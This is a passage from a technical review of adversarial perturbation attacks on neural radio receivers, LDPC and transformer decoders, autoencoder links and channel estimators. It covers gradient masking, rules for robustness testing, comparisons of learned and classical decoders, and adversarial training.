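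Researchers who train decoders had already run into this problem. *Learning to Decode Protograph LDPC Codes* (2021) reports vanishing gradients in networks built from 25 or 50 decoder iterations. *LDPC Decoding with Degree-Specific Neural Message Weights and RCQ Decoding* (2023) reports exploding gradients in a 50-iteration decoder with a simplified check rule. Decoders therefore differ in how badly they mask gradients, and Saini and colleagues tested only one.

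They attribute the loss of gradient to saturation of the tanh function in the check rule. The calculation above supports this only in part. The rule blocks changes to the confident LLRs but passes changes to the least confident one almost unchanged, so a check does not erase the gradient in exact arithmetic. It can in single precision, where $\tanh(\ell/2)$ rounds to exactly 1 once the LLR exceeds about 18.

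The cross-entropy loss may also shrink the gradient. For a correct bit with an LLR of size $L$, its derivative with respect to the LLR is about $e^{-L}$ in size, which is $9\times10^{-4}$ at $L = 7$ and $10^{-7}$ at $L = 16$. If ten decoder iterations raise $L$ from 7 to 16, the gradient shrinks by the observed factor even if the checks pass it on in full. The measurements do not separate the two causes, because each extra iteration both adds a round of checks and makes the bits more certain. Applying a loss that does not saturate to the decoder's output would separate them.

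*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a close precedent from image classification. In one defence, several networks each predicted one bit of an error-correcting code, and its developers reported 57% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues removed the saturating function at each network's output, replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss, and repeated the search from different starting points. Accuracy fell below 5%.

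### Two objectives that restore the attack

Saini and colleagues tried two ways to avoid the masked gradient. The first sums the cross-entropy after every decoder iteration. Gradients from the early iterations pass through few rounds of decoding and remain large, so they dominate the total gradient. Training methods for neural decoders also sum the loss this way.

The other objective leaves the decoder out of the gradient. It scores each LLR entering the decoder, signed so that a positive value favours the correct bit, by how far it falls short of a margin of 2 (about 88% confidence). A bit with an LLR of 9 scores 0, one at 0.5 scores 1.5, and a wrong bit at −3 scores 5. Maximising the average score pushes weakly correct bits over the decision boundary and makes wrong bits more confidently wrong, both of which make decoding harder. The BLER measurement still includes the decoder.

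The PGD perturbations from both objectives raised the BLER to about 1 at every PSR tested, down to −12 dB, on the channels they were designed for. Saini and colleagues then applied the same perturbations to a separate batch of channels, and the table gives the resulting BLER.

| Receiver | Objective | PSR −12 dB | PSR −4 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralReceiver | Every decoder iteration | 0.00014 | 0.77 |
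| NeuralReceiver | Margin on LLRs | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| DeepRx | Every decoder iteration | 0.000014 | 0.54 |
| DeepRx | Margin on LLRs | 0.030 | 0.72 |

On the NeuralReceiver, the margin objective reached a BLER of about 0.5 at a PSR of −10 dB, where the perturbation is weaker than the receiver's own noise. The objective that covers every iteration needed −5 dB to reach the same BLER, and Gaussian noise needed −1.5 dB. On DeepRx, each perturbation needed 1 to 3 dB more. At −8 dB, the margin attack caused a BLER of 0.29 on DeepRx, about 10,000 times the rate under Gaussian noise.

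The comparison that made the standard attack look like noise also used unseen channels, and the paper gives same-channel results only for the two new objectives. The standard attack may therefore have seemed weak partly because it transfers poorly between channels. At −12 dB, the attack on every iteration did little on unseen channels but broke nearly every block on the channels it was computed for. The gradient measurements are better evidence of masking than the BLER curves.

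The margin attack probably transfers well because it concentrates its energy on the OFDM symbols that carry pilots, whose positions are the same for every channel. The 1,392 data cells would fill 12 symbols of 116 subcarriers, leaving two of the 14 symbols for pilots. Putting all the attack energy into those two symbols, instead of spreading it over all 14, gives seven times as much energy per cell. That is a gain of 8.5 dB, the same as the margin attack's advantage over Gaussian noise. The match may be a coincidence, but it raises the question of how much the exact shape of the perturbation contributes.

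Using PyJama, the jamming library described earlier, Ulbricht and colleagues trained a jammer that sends Gaussian noise and controls only how its power is divided among the 14 symbols. Against a conventional receiver serving four users, evenly spread jamming caused a BLER of about 7%, while the trained jammer caused up to 90% with the same power. Gaussian noise confined to the pilot symbols would therefore be a more informative control for the neural receivers, but Saini and colleagues did not include it.

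They also added the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas, with perfect timing and frequency and no channel between attacker and receiver. They describe the result as a vulnerability of the receiver model, not as an attack someone could carry out by radio. The unknown phase of a real attacker's channel may matter less here than it does for modulation classifiers, because the unseen channels had random phases and so the perturbation's phase relative to the legitimate signal was already random. Fading across the band, timing errors and path loss remain untested.

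### Bit recovery under power and peak limits

An earlier study, *AIR* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2023), attacked *DeepReceiver* (Zheng, Chen and Yang, 2020), a convolutional network that replaces the decoder too and turns received samples directly into data bits. Each message had 32 bits, which a simple Hamming code expanded to 56. The network receives 448 complex samples per message and has one two-way classifier for each data bit. Because the chain has no belief propagation, the attack could use the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy.

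The AIR study limits the perturbation's peak power as well as its average power, because a transmitter's amplifier distorts signals with high peaks. In the main tests, the peak limit was 2 dB above the average. Chen, Ge and colleagues enforced it by clipping the waveform and then rescaling it to the intended power, which pushes the peaks slightly back over the limit. The attacks did more harm under looser peak limits but still worked when the perturbation's amplitude was constant.

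At a PSR of −5 dB, measured at the receiver, even the one-step attack raised the bit error rate to at least 20%. PGD with three steps did more harm, and all the gradient attacks did far more harm than Gaussian noise of the same power. Adding steps increased the damage until it levelled off. Perturbations designed on substitute networks also worked, and substitutes that recovered bits more accurately produced more harmful perturbations.

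A universal perturbation, which needs no access to the current signal, was weaker but still effective. At −10 dB and the best signal-to-noise ratio tested, it raised the bit error rate from about $10^{-5}$ to more than 5%. The study compares the attack with noise only at −5 dB, so it is unclear how much of this increase would also occur with noise at −10 dB. The study also models the attacker's channel as a constant gain, which leaves out fading and errors in phase and timing.

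### Rules for testing

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) contains a checklist based on defences that later work had broken. The checklist was written mainly for image classifiers, but several items apply directly to radio receivers.

Every attack needs a control with random noise of equal power. An attack that does no more harm than the noise has probably failed, since almost any receiver is more sensitive to perturbations in some directions than in others. The noise should also be placed where the attack is, for example on the pilot symbols. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a defence called Sabre, whose developers excluded tests with random noise, saying that they considered only gradient-based attacks. Fixing one line of code was enough to break the defence.

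Testers should design the attack against the final system, including any defence, because reusing an older attack can overstate the defence's gain, as it would have for Zhai and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, although the developers of nearly all of them had already tested them with adapted attacks. Some systems need a different kind of attack. A conventional receive chain has no gradient for an attacker to follow, so Zhang and colleagues exploited weak points in the structure of its LDPC code, such as short loops among its parity checks.

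However, the gradient does not have to pass through the whole system. The strongest attack on the neural receivers left out the decoder during the search and included it only when measuring the damage.

Testing with several similar attacks that share one objective is not enough. Catak and colleagues tested a channel estimator with BIM, MIM and PGD, which all follow the same gradient and fail together if it is masked. Ulbricht and colleagues point out a separate problem with cross-entropy. A single badly wrong bit can make it arbitrarily large, so an attack that maximises it may ruin a few bits when it could have damaged many. They instead used the average absolute difference between the true bits and the estimated probabilities.

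A stronger attack has to do at least as much harm as a weaker one. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps until the result stops changing, and raising the perturbation budget until the attack always succeeds. An attacker with enough power can replace the received signal, so a receiver that appears to work however large the budget is evidence that the attack is broken. The attack has failed if 100 steps of PGD do no better than one step of FGM, or if a larger budget does no more harm, as with the distilled estimator of Catak and colleagues.

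Tests of a link that carries data should report the share of decoded blocks that fail. At a bit error rate of 5%, a 32-bit message has 1.6 wrong bits on average. If the errors are independent, 81% of messages contain at least one, but if they cluster, the share could be far lower. Bit errors before decoding and NMSE are even less direct measures of block failure.

The table compares four of the studies on these points.

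| Study | Equal-power noise control | Attack designed for the tested system | Objectives | More steps or budget did more harm | Error reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catak and colleagues | No | Standard attacks, not adapted to the defence | Estimation error | No, for PGD on the defended network | Estimation error |
| Zhai and colleagues | Yes | Yes, including the defended system | Estimation and reconstruction error | Yes, for budget | Reconstruction error, beamforming rate |
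| Chen, Ge and colleagues | Yes, at −5 dB | Yes | Cross-entropy | Yes | Bit error rate |
| Saini and colleagues | Yes, but not confined to pilots | Yes | Two cross-entropy losses and a margin loss | For budget, yes; for steps, not with the end-to-end loss | BLER |

A test that follows every rule can still miss a better attack, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass their entire checklist.

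## Learned components compared with the classical ones they replace

Classical methods also have a gap between benign and adversarial error, so a learned component that is sensitive to designed perturbations is not necessarily worse than the method it replaces. An engineer choosing between them needs to know which gap is larger under the same attack budget. Two papers from early 2026 measure this and reach opposite conclusions.

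### Transformer decoders and belief propagation

*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (Lei, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) compares three neural decoders with two classical ones on short codes of 49 to 128 coded bits. Two of the neural decoders, ECCT and CrossMPT, are transformers that take the strength of each received value and a list of the failed parity checks, and output the codeword. The third, DDECC, is a diffusion model. The classical decoders are sum-product, the belief propagation described earlier, and min-sum, an approximation to it that requires less computation. Both ran for at most ten iterations.

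The simulated transmitter sends each coded bit as +1 or −1 (BPSK modulation) over a channel that adds only Gaussian noise. The researchers trained ECCT and CrossMPT at SNRs from 2 to 8 dB per data bit and tested them on a million frames per code at 4 to 6 dB. The decoders' input includes hard yes-or-no decisions, which have no useful gradient, so the attacks averaged the gradient over many copies of the input with extra noise added.

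Among the decoders attacked directly, CrossMPT's performance fell the most, from one failed frame in 50,000 without an attack to one in 26 under PGD, on a 49-bit LDPC code at 6 dB. The table gives the number of frames per failure for a 121-bit LDPC code at 6 dB, so higher is better. The universal and PGD perturbations were designed against ECCT and reused on the other decoders.

| Decoder | No attack | Random noise | Universal | PGD |
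|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 11,000 | 3,600 | 800 | 17 |
| CrossMPT | 17,000 | 3,800 | 880 | 55 |
| DDECC | 14,000 | 3,200 | 950 | 73 |
| Min-sum | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that the benign gains of neural decoders may come with reduced robustness. The benign gain is hard to see on this code, where sum-product failed on about 67 frames in a million, CrossMPT on 59 and ECCT on 91. The difference between sum-product and CrossMPT could be chance.

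In the table's transfer results, a perturbation computed on ECCT does almost as much harm to CrossMPT and DDECC as to ECCT itself, so the three networks seem to share sensitive directions that belief propagation lacks. Belief propagation may have others, but the researchers did not search for them. That search needs care, because Saini and colleagues found that a standard gradient attack through an LDPC decoder can fail even when the receiver is fragile.

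The size of the effect is harder to trust. The researchers limited each perturbation to 0.001 times the length of the received signal and described this as a thousandth of the signal's energy. But energy is proportional to the square of the length, so the ratio is a millionth, or −60 dB. On the 49-bit code at 6 dB, a perturbation of this length is 0.016 times the noise's standard deviation along any one direction.

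The limit used earlier to check the OFDM detector also applies here. A perturbation of this length, chosen without knowledge of the noise, can raise a failure rate of one in 50,000 by at most 7% for any decoder. For CrossMPT on this code, the reported failure rate rises fivefold under random noise and 78-fold under a universal perturbation. Even if the budget were a thousandth of the energy, the rate could rise at most about sevenfold. A 78-fold rise requires a perturbation at least 70 times as long as the stated one.

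PGD adapts to the noise, so the limit does not apply to it. Its result would still require about 4% of received frames to lie within 0.016 standard deviations of a frame that CrossMPT decodes incorrectly, although it decodes only one frame in 50,000 incorrectly.

Changing the budget does not explain the random-noise column either. Adding weak random noise to Gaussian noise has the same effect on any decoder as slightly lowering the SNR. Between 5 and 6 dB, the failure rates of CrossMPT and sum-product on the 121-bit code both fall by a factor of about 30. Random noise that multiplies CrossMPT's failure rate by 4.5 is therefore equivalent to lowering the SNR by about 0.45 dB. The same noise should multiply sum-product's rate by almost 5, but the reported increase is 7%. The most likely explanations are that the neural decoders were tested with stronger noise than the classical ones, or that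 their clean and attacked results came from different test conditions. Either would exaggerate the contrast between learned and classical decoders.

### A learned code that was harder to attack

Zhang and colleagues compared complete links instead of decoders. The learned link uses deep joint source-channel coding (DeepJSCC), in which one network turns an image directly into radio symbols and another reconstructs the image from the received symbols. The classical link compresses the image with the BPG format, protects the bits with an LDPC code and sends them with QPSK or 16-QAM. Both links used 768 symbols and the same transmit power to send a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

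The attacker knows the whole system and sees the received signal before choosing a perturbation. The score is the lowest attack power that pushes the distortion past a fixed level. For images, this level is a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 15 dB, or a mean squared error of about 0.03 for pixel values from 0 to 1. In a second experiment, on channel-state feedback, it is a normalized mean squared error (NMSE) of −16 dB.

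The researchers attacked the classical link through the structure of its LDPC code. They scored each coded bit by how many other bits it influences through shared parity checks, how many short loops it belongs to, and how weakly the checks constrain it. The attack lowered the confidence of all the received symbols, with ten times the weight on the highest-scoring bits, until decoding failed. It needed about a third as much power as an attack trained by reinforcement learning. Against the learned link, they increased the distortion in small gradient steps until it crossed the threshold.

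At 12 dB SNR, the image attack needed a power of 0.0075 against QPSK with a rate-5/6 code and 0.11 against DeepJSCC, about 14 times as much. For channel-state feedback at 10 dB, the attack needed 0.031 against the classical link and 0.5 against the learned one, 16 times as much. The classical link kept the 256 largest of 1,024 channel coefficients and sent each with 8 bits.

The unit of these figures is unclear. Zhang and colleagues define attack power as the total energy of the perturbation. Each symbol has energy 1, and reversing even one noise-free QPSK bit takes 0.5, so a total of 0.0075 would be too little. The figures make more sense as averages per symbol, which gives PSRs of −21 dB for the classical image link and −10 dB for the learned one.

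On that reading, the feedback result overstates the learned link's robustness. An attacker can move the signals for two different channels to their midpoint, so that the receiver gets the same signal for both and cannot estimate both accurately. For pairs of unrelated channels, this takes an average power of at most 0.5 per symbol and raises the average NMSE to at least −3 dB. With the same power, the gradient search reached only −16 dB. It therefore probably missed much stronger perturbations, and the factor of 16 is an overestimate unless the attack on the classical link fell equally short.

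### The smoothness argument

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by the smoothness of the learned decoder. Let $G$ be the decoder's largest gain at any input, $D_0$ the benign distortion, $D^*$ the target distortion, $N$ the number of symbols and $\sigma^2$ the noise energy per symbol. The argument starts from the bound on worst-case error given earlier, rearranged for the attack energy $\rho$:

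$$\rho \ge \frac{\left(\sqrt{D^*}-\sqrt{D_0}\right)^2}{G^2}.$$

The next step is an upper limit on the benign distortion,

$$D_0 \le N\sigma^2G^2,$$

and combining the two gives

$$\rho \ge \left(\frac{\sqrt{D^*}}{G}-\sqrt{N\sigma^2}\right)^2.$$

A smaller $G$ therefore means the attacker needs more power. The researchers argue that training on noisy channels forces $G$ to be small, because otherwise the benign distortion would be high.

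That last inference is the weak step, because a decoder can have low benign distortion and still have a large gain in one direction. In the image link, one such direction could be enough to lose the advantage. Suppose a decoder has a gain of 0.3 along every direction. At 12 dB SNR, the noise then causes a mean squared error of 0.0014, a PSNR of 28.5 dB. Raising the gain to 4 along one of the 768 directions lowers the PSNR by only 0.9 dB, but an attacker with a power of 0.0075 per symbol, the figure for the classical link, can then add an error of 0.03 and reach the failure threshold.

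The derivation has two other problems. The limit on $D_0$ leaves out the error the decoder makes without noise, which is not zero for a compressed image. The final formula also holds only while the expression in brackets is positive. In the image experiment at 12 dB, the expression turns negative when $G$ exceeds about 1.4, and squaring it then gives a positive bound that has no basis. For a decoder with a very large gain, the formula implies that an attacker needs at least as much energy as the noise, whereas such a decoder could fail under a much weaker attack.

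The experiments do not measure $G$, so they do not test the explanation. Estimating the largest gain at a sample of received signals would be straightforward, because the network is differentiable. Fallahreyhani, Azmi and Mokari (2026), in *TwinViT-DeepJSCC*, caution that a system robust to random channel noise may not be robust to optimised perturbations, and propose a version of DeepJSCC explicitly protected against them.

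### End-to-end autoencoders

The comparison is older for end-to-end autoencoders, which learn the transmitted signal as well as the receiver. Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, attacked autoencoders that send one of 16 messages (4 bits) in seven complex symbols. The natural classical baseline is BPSK with the Hamming (7,4) code, which also carries 4 bits in seven symbols. With a decoder that picks the most likely codeword, it has about the same benign BLER as the autoencoder.

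The attacker does not know which message is being sent, so Sadeghi and Larsson built a universal perturbation from ten random messages. They computed it on a fully connected autoencoder, shifted it randomly in time, and used it against a convolutional autoencoder and the classical scheme. At a PSR of −6 dB, measured at the receiver, the perturbation harmed the convolutional autoencoder more than Gaussian jamming of the same power did. The classical scheme had roughly the same BLER under both attacks, and they conclude that it is more robust than the autoencoder.

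However, that perturbation was designed for an autoencoder, and an attack designed for the Hamming code does better. The nearest codewords differ in three symbols of +1 or −1, so they are $2\sqrt{3} = 3.46$ apart, and noise causes an error when it carries the signal past the midpoint, 1.73 away. At −6 dB the attacker's perturbation has energy $7 \times 0.251 = 1.76$ and length 1.33. If the attacker puts all of it on three symbols in which two codewords differ, the distance to the midpoint shrinks from 1.73 to 0.41 for the two of the 16 messages that have the targeted signs on those symbols.

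At an SNR of 8 dB per data bit, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.37, so these two messages fail about 14% of the time. Averaged over all messages, the BLER is a little under 2%, compared with about 0.3% under Gaussian jamming of equal power and 0.001% without an attack. At 12 dB, the designed perturbation does about 30 times as much harm as jamming. A classical scheme can therefore also be much more vulnerable to a designed perturbation than to jamming, at least when the attacker has perfect timing and phase.

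Sadeghi and Larsson also found that the classical scheme had a lower BLER than the autoencoder under jamming alone. The comparison is fair because the jamming was not tailored to either system. The result is odd, though, because Gaussian jamming has the same effect as a lower SNR, so two systems that perform alike in ordinary noise should also perform alike under jamming.

*A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (2021) repeats the conclusion that autoencoders degrade more than conventional systems under attack, and proposes a more robust autoencoder. The choice of baseline also affects comparisons without an attack. In *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System* (2025), the autoencoder beats BPSK with the Hamming code, but the classical receiver makes a hard decision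 on each bit before decoding, which discards the confidence information that an ideal decoder uses.

Newer studies model the attacker more realistically but do not include the classical scheme in their comparisons. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates four attackers with 16 antennas each, one for each of four receivers. A network sets the attackers' power so that their signals do not add up at the wrong receiver and reveal the attackers, and a generator adapts the perturbation to the attack channel. The paper compares this attack only with other attacks.

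*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to search for universal perturbations. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates, then recombines and mutates the best ones. At 4 dB and a PSR of −6 dB, a perturbation designed for one fully connected autoencoder raised the BLER of others from about 2.5% to between 7.4% and 8.0%. The BLER of a convolutional autoencoder rose from 2.4% to 8.7%.

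At 4 dB, the same calculation gives a BLER of roughly 6% to 11% for the Hamming code under a perturbation designed for it, up from about 1.4%. The learned systems are therefore not clearly more fragile than the classical one at this size.

Ho and colleagues also tested the attack under fading, timing errors and frequency errors. It still raised the BLER above that of the same channel without an attack, though by less when the path loss was strong. A score computed while designing an attack can overstate its effect. When their search used one noise sample per message, the best perturbation appeared to cause a BLER of 68%, but it caused 24% on fresh noise.

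The receiver in these autoencoders takes only 14 real numbers as input. Sadeghi and Larsson point out that effective attacks are generally easier to find in higher dimensions, so similar robustness here does not imply similar robustness in a neural receiver with thousands of inputs.

### Designing an attack for each system

*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) provides the comparison that Lei and colleagues and the autoencoder studies left out, but for medical imaging. They reconstructed ten knee scans from a quarter of the usual MRI measurements using four methods: U-net, VarNet, a network that fits itself to each scan without training data, and a classical method that looks for an image with few nonzero wavelet coefficients. They computed perturbations separately for each method and then applied every perturbation to all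 four.

Perturbations designed for U-net had a relatively mild effect on the classical method, while those designed for the classical method damaged it badly and had only a mild effect on U-net. This accounts for the earlier result of Antun and colleagues, who attacked only the networks and found the classical method unaffected. Attacking only the classical method would have favoured the networks just as strongly. For decoders, the missing test is to design a perturbation against sum-product and apply it to both sum-product and ECCT.

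In Darestani and colleagues' plots, the untrained network was slightly more robust than U-net and the classical method, and VarNet was slightly less robust. They warn against ranking the methods from these results, because the search is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation and may come closer to it for some methods than for others. The same caution applies to the factors of 14 and 16 in Zhang and colleagues, who used a different kind of search on each link.

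Classical methods also depend on data. When Darestani and colleagues moved from one knee dataset to another, all the methods lost a similar amount of accuracy. Even the untrained methods did, because their few settings had been tuned on the first dataset.

### Training noise

ECCT, CrossMPT, the autoencoders and DeepJSCC all learned from noisy signals, yet some looked robust and others fragile. Noisy training alone does not explain this difference. How far the perturbation goes beyond the training noise matters more.

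Ho and colleagues trained their autoencoders at 1 dB SNR. For a seven-symbol autoencoder, a perturbation at −6 dB is then about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the training noise in any one direction. Training noise often goes that far, so the network has learned to decode such inputs and should respond much like an ideal decoder.

For the DeepJSCC link, by contrast, the perturbation that broke it at 12 dB is, on the per-symbol reading, about 37 times as long as the noise's standard deviation along any one direction. Noise at that SNR would never produce anything similar in training. If the decoder does tolerate weaker perturbations in that range, it must be because of how the network generalizes to signals it has not seen, which can differ between architectures or training runs.

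### Sudden failure and the choice of score

A coded classical link has almost constant quality until the decoder fails, and then it loses nearly everything, which Zhang and colleagues call the cliff effect. The quality of the learned link declines gradually. If the two are compared by the lowest attack power that causes a given distortion, the result can therefore reverse when a different distortion level is chosen.

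Suppose the classical image link has a mean squared error of 0.003 until decoding fails at an attack power of 0.0075. Suppose the learned link's error starts at 0.002 and rises linearly with attack power, reaching the 15 dB threshold at 0.11. The two starting errors are invented, and the two attack powers are the reported ones. At the 15 dB threshold, the attacker needs more than 14 times as much power against the learned link. At a threshold of 24.6 dB, which is an error of 0.0035, the learned link fails at a power of 0.0056, while the classical link holds until 0.0075. The classical link would therefore suit an application that needs a nearly perfect image, and the learned link would suit one that can use a rough image.

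Reporting the whole curve of distortion against attack power would remove the need to choose a threshold. The curve should also show the spread between frames, since the same average can result from all images getting slightly worse or from a few being lost.

Decoder failure rates fall so steeply with SNR that a modest loss of signal quality multiplies them many times, so the ratio of perturbed to clean failure rates makes small effects look large. At 6 dB, the universal perturbation raises ECCT's failure rate on the 121-bit code about 14-fold. Based on interpolation between ECCT's clean results at 5 and 6 dB, this is equivalent to losing 0.6 dB of SNR, which a transmitter could make up with 15% more power. Sum-product loses the equivalent of about 0.1 dB under the transferred perturbation. CrossMPT loses about 1.7 dB under the PGD perturbation, which is serious, but an attacker would have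 to observe the noise to apply that perturbation.

An attack's effect, measured in decibels, can be compared directly with the gain that justified using the network. On the 121-bit code, CrossMPT's advantage over sum-product without an attack is at most about 0.1 dB, and the same universal perturbation degrades its performance by about 0.9 dB. If those measurements were right, the loss would be several times the gain. On the 128-bit polar code, CrossMPT's advantage without an attack is about 0.7 dB, since it needs only about 5.3 dB to match sum-product's failure rate at 6 dB. There it still does slightly better under the universal perturbation, with one failure in 920 frames compared with one in 600 for sum-product.

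## Training for robustness and what it costs

If a learned component loses more under attack than it gained over the classical method, engineers can retrain it instead of discarding it, usually by adversarial training, which adds attacked signals to the training data. This can lower the error under attack, but it often raises the error when there is no attack. Many published gains come from tests in which the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

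### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the network weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training adds the loss under the worst perturbation within a budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\,L\big(f_\theta(\mathbf{y}),\mathbf{h}\big) + (1-\gamma)\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(\mathbf{y}+\boldsymbol{\delta}),\mathbf{h}\big)\right].$$

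Here $L$ is the loss, for example the squared estimation error, and the average runs over channels and noise. The weight $\gamma$ is 1 for ordinary training and 0 for training only on attacked signals. Zhai and colleagues used an objective of this form for channel-state feedback but replaced the inner search with a generator network.

The weight matters because, as in the subspace model, early gains in robustness raise benign error less than later gains of the same size. In the worked example, with a PSR of −10 dB, equal weights give 87% of the reduction in worst-case error that $\gamma = 0$ gives, with 40% of the rise in benign error. Raising the budget $\varepsilon$ makes both changes larger.

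The accuracy lost to robust training also depends on which perturbations the training covers. A network trained against every perturbation of a given length gives up accuracy to resist some that no radio channel could deliver. In the Wi-Fi sensing study, realistic constraints at least halved the success of most attacks on activity recognition.

### One training step

Training alternates between attacking the network and updating it. One step goes as follows:

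1. Draw a batch of channels and fresh noise, and compute the received pilots.
2. Freeze the weights. For each example, search for a harmful perturbation with FGM or PGD.
3. Compute the loss on the clean pilots and on the perturbed ones, and add them with weights $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$.
4. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as constants, and take one step downhill.

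Danskin's theorem justifies treating the perturbations as constants, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights, because at a maximum a small shift in the perturbation has no first-order effect on the loss. The theorem requires the true maximum, but FGM and PGD only approximate it. With a weak search, training can reduce the loss by making harmful perturbations harder to find without removing them.

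Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training computes one gradient per update, while adversarial training computes about $k+2$: $k$ to search for the perturbation, one for the clean loss and one for the perturbed loss. One-step FGM therefore roughly triples the computation, and ten-step PGD multiplies it by about 12. The trained network is the same size, so the receiver does no extra work in operation.

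### A channel estimator trained against jamming

Mendonça and colleagues applied this method to an OFDM channel estimator. Their simulated link has 64 subcarriers, all carrying pilots during estimation, and uses a standard pedestrian channel model. The cyclic prefix is only half as long as the echoes require, so least squares is inaccurate even when the noise is weak. A network with one hidden layer refines the least-squares estimate, which is split into 128 real numbers. They trained a separate network for each SNR on 3,000 examples. The training target was a noisy version of the channel, since a real receiver never has the true one.

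They tested three attacks:

- **Random jamming** adds Gaussian noise to the received pilots and requires no knowledge of the network.
- **Inner-receiver invasion** assumes that the attacker has compromised the receiver and can change the least-squares estimate directly. One FGSM step moves every real and imaginary part by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the network's error.
- **Eavesdropping-assisted jamming** tries to deliver the same perturbation by radio. Two sensors near the legitimate devices exchange a known message and estimate the channel. The jammer uses their estimate to compute the perturbation, then multiplies it by the pilots and divides it by the channel so that the intended pattern arrives.

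In the equations for the radio attack, the jammer's signal passes through the same channel as the transmitter's, which would be accurate only if the two were in the same place. The simulation also leaves out timing errors and any mismatch between the sensors' estimate and the victim's.

In the first experiment, the network trained on FGSM perturbations with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and no separate benign term. Inner-receiver invasion harmed the ordinary network more than the other attacks did. The transmitted attack had a similar effect to random jamming and also badly degraded least squares. The researchers suspected that their perturbation was too strong.

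They then changed what the attacker maximises to

$$L\big(f_\theta(\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\mathrm{LS}}+\boldsymbol{\eta}),\mathbf{h}\big) - \lambda\,L\big(\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\mathrm{LS}}+\boldsymbol{\eta},\mathbf{h}\big),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ is the perturbation. The second term penalises perturbations that also harm the least-squares estimate, so the attack concentrates on weaknesses specific to the network. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and a budget that shrinks by 20% for every 5 dB of SNR, the hardened network did about as well as the ordinary one without an attack, or better. The researchers report that adversarial training significantly improved the network's estimates under the learned attacks. They plot the errors against SNR without tabulating them.

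The second term reverses the perturbation entries where the penalty outweighs the network's gradient. It does not make the perturbation smaller, because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry. A real attacker has no reason to avoid degrading the least-squares estimate, except perhaps to avoid detection, so the modified attack is weaker than it could be.

The attacks also differ in strength. By the stated formulas, FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ adds an energy of 0.0002 per subcarrier, while random jamming has a variance of 0.01, which is 17 dB more. At an SNR of 25 dB in the second experiment, the difference is 21 dB. Because of this difference, the fact that random jamming did the most harm in that experiment does not show that designing a perturbation has no benefit.

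The perturbation budget is small compared with the receiver's noise. If the channel and pilots have energy 1 per subcarrier, the perturbation in the second experiment is about 0.8 times the noise's standard deviation along any one direction at an SNR of 20 dB, and 1.7 times at 30 dB. Ordinary training noise already contains disturbances of that size, so learning to resist them should do little harm to performance. The perturbed examples may also have acted as extra training data, which would help a network trained on only 3,000 examples.

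The attack formula does not distinguish between the hardened network and the ordinary one, so it is unclear which network's gradient the final attacks used. Training and testing also used the same one-step search. A ten-step PGD attack on the hardened weights, over a range of perturbation budgets, would be a much stronger test.

### Training on perturbations that do not change

*A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* found a much larger loss of performance on clean signals. Its autoencoder, which sends 4 bits in seven symbols, was trained on both clean signals and signals with a universal perturbation. This greatly lowered the BLER under the perturbations used in training, but considerably raised it when there was no attack. The defence failed against perturbations computed on a different architecture.

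The researchers call this adversarial training, but they prepared the perturbations in advance and did not regenerate them as the network changed. A decoder can learn to compensate for one fixed perturbation without becoming less sensitive to perturbations in other directions. It must also assign each codeword and its shifted copy to the same message, which can leave less margin for noise.

Their alternative trains the decoder against a generator network. The generator receives the transmitted signal and produces a perturbation, scaled by 0.2, that increases the decoder's loss, while the decoder learns to reduce its loss on both clean and perturbed signals. A penalty on the gradients of both networks keeps training stable. The system stayed close to its no-attack BLER under the unfamiliar perturbations and performed well on clean signals.

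This is much closer to the min-max objective, so the comparison is largely between fixed and changing perturbations. Zhai and colleagues also found that training against an attacker that keeps learning gives a much better defence than training against a fixed one. They designed a new attack for their defended system, whereas the autoencoder researchers computed the test perturbations on a standard decoder and used them against every system, including the classical one.

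Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, also trained on perturbations of an earlier network. Their classifiers identify the protocol or modulation of a signal in shared spectrum. On the public modulation dataset, they varied the FGSM budget from 0.00025 to 0.005 per value. The waveforms they plot stay within ±0.015, so the largest budget corresponds to a PSR of at least about −10 dB.

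A classifier trained at a budget of 0.005 was also more accurate than the ordinary one under attacks at 0.0025 and 0.001, because FGSM perturbations of different sizes point in the same direction. Under much weaker attacks, it could be less accurate than the ordinary classifier. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained one classifier per budget and a separate network that estimates the attacker's budget and selects a classifier. The estimator picked the correct budget out of four 72% of the time. It identified 69% of clean signals as clean and sent the other 31% to a classifier meant for attacked signals.

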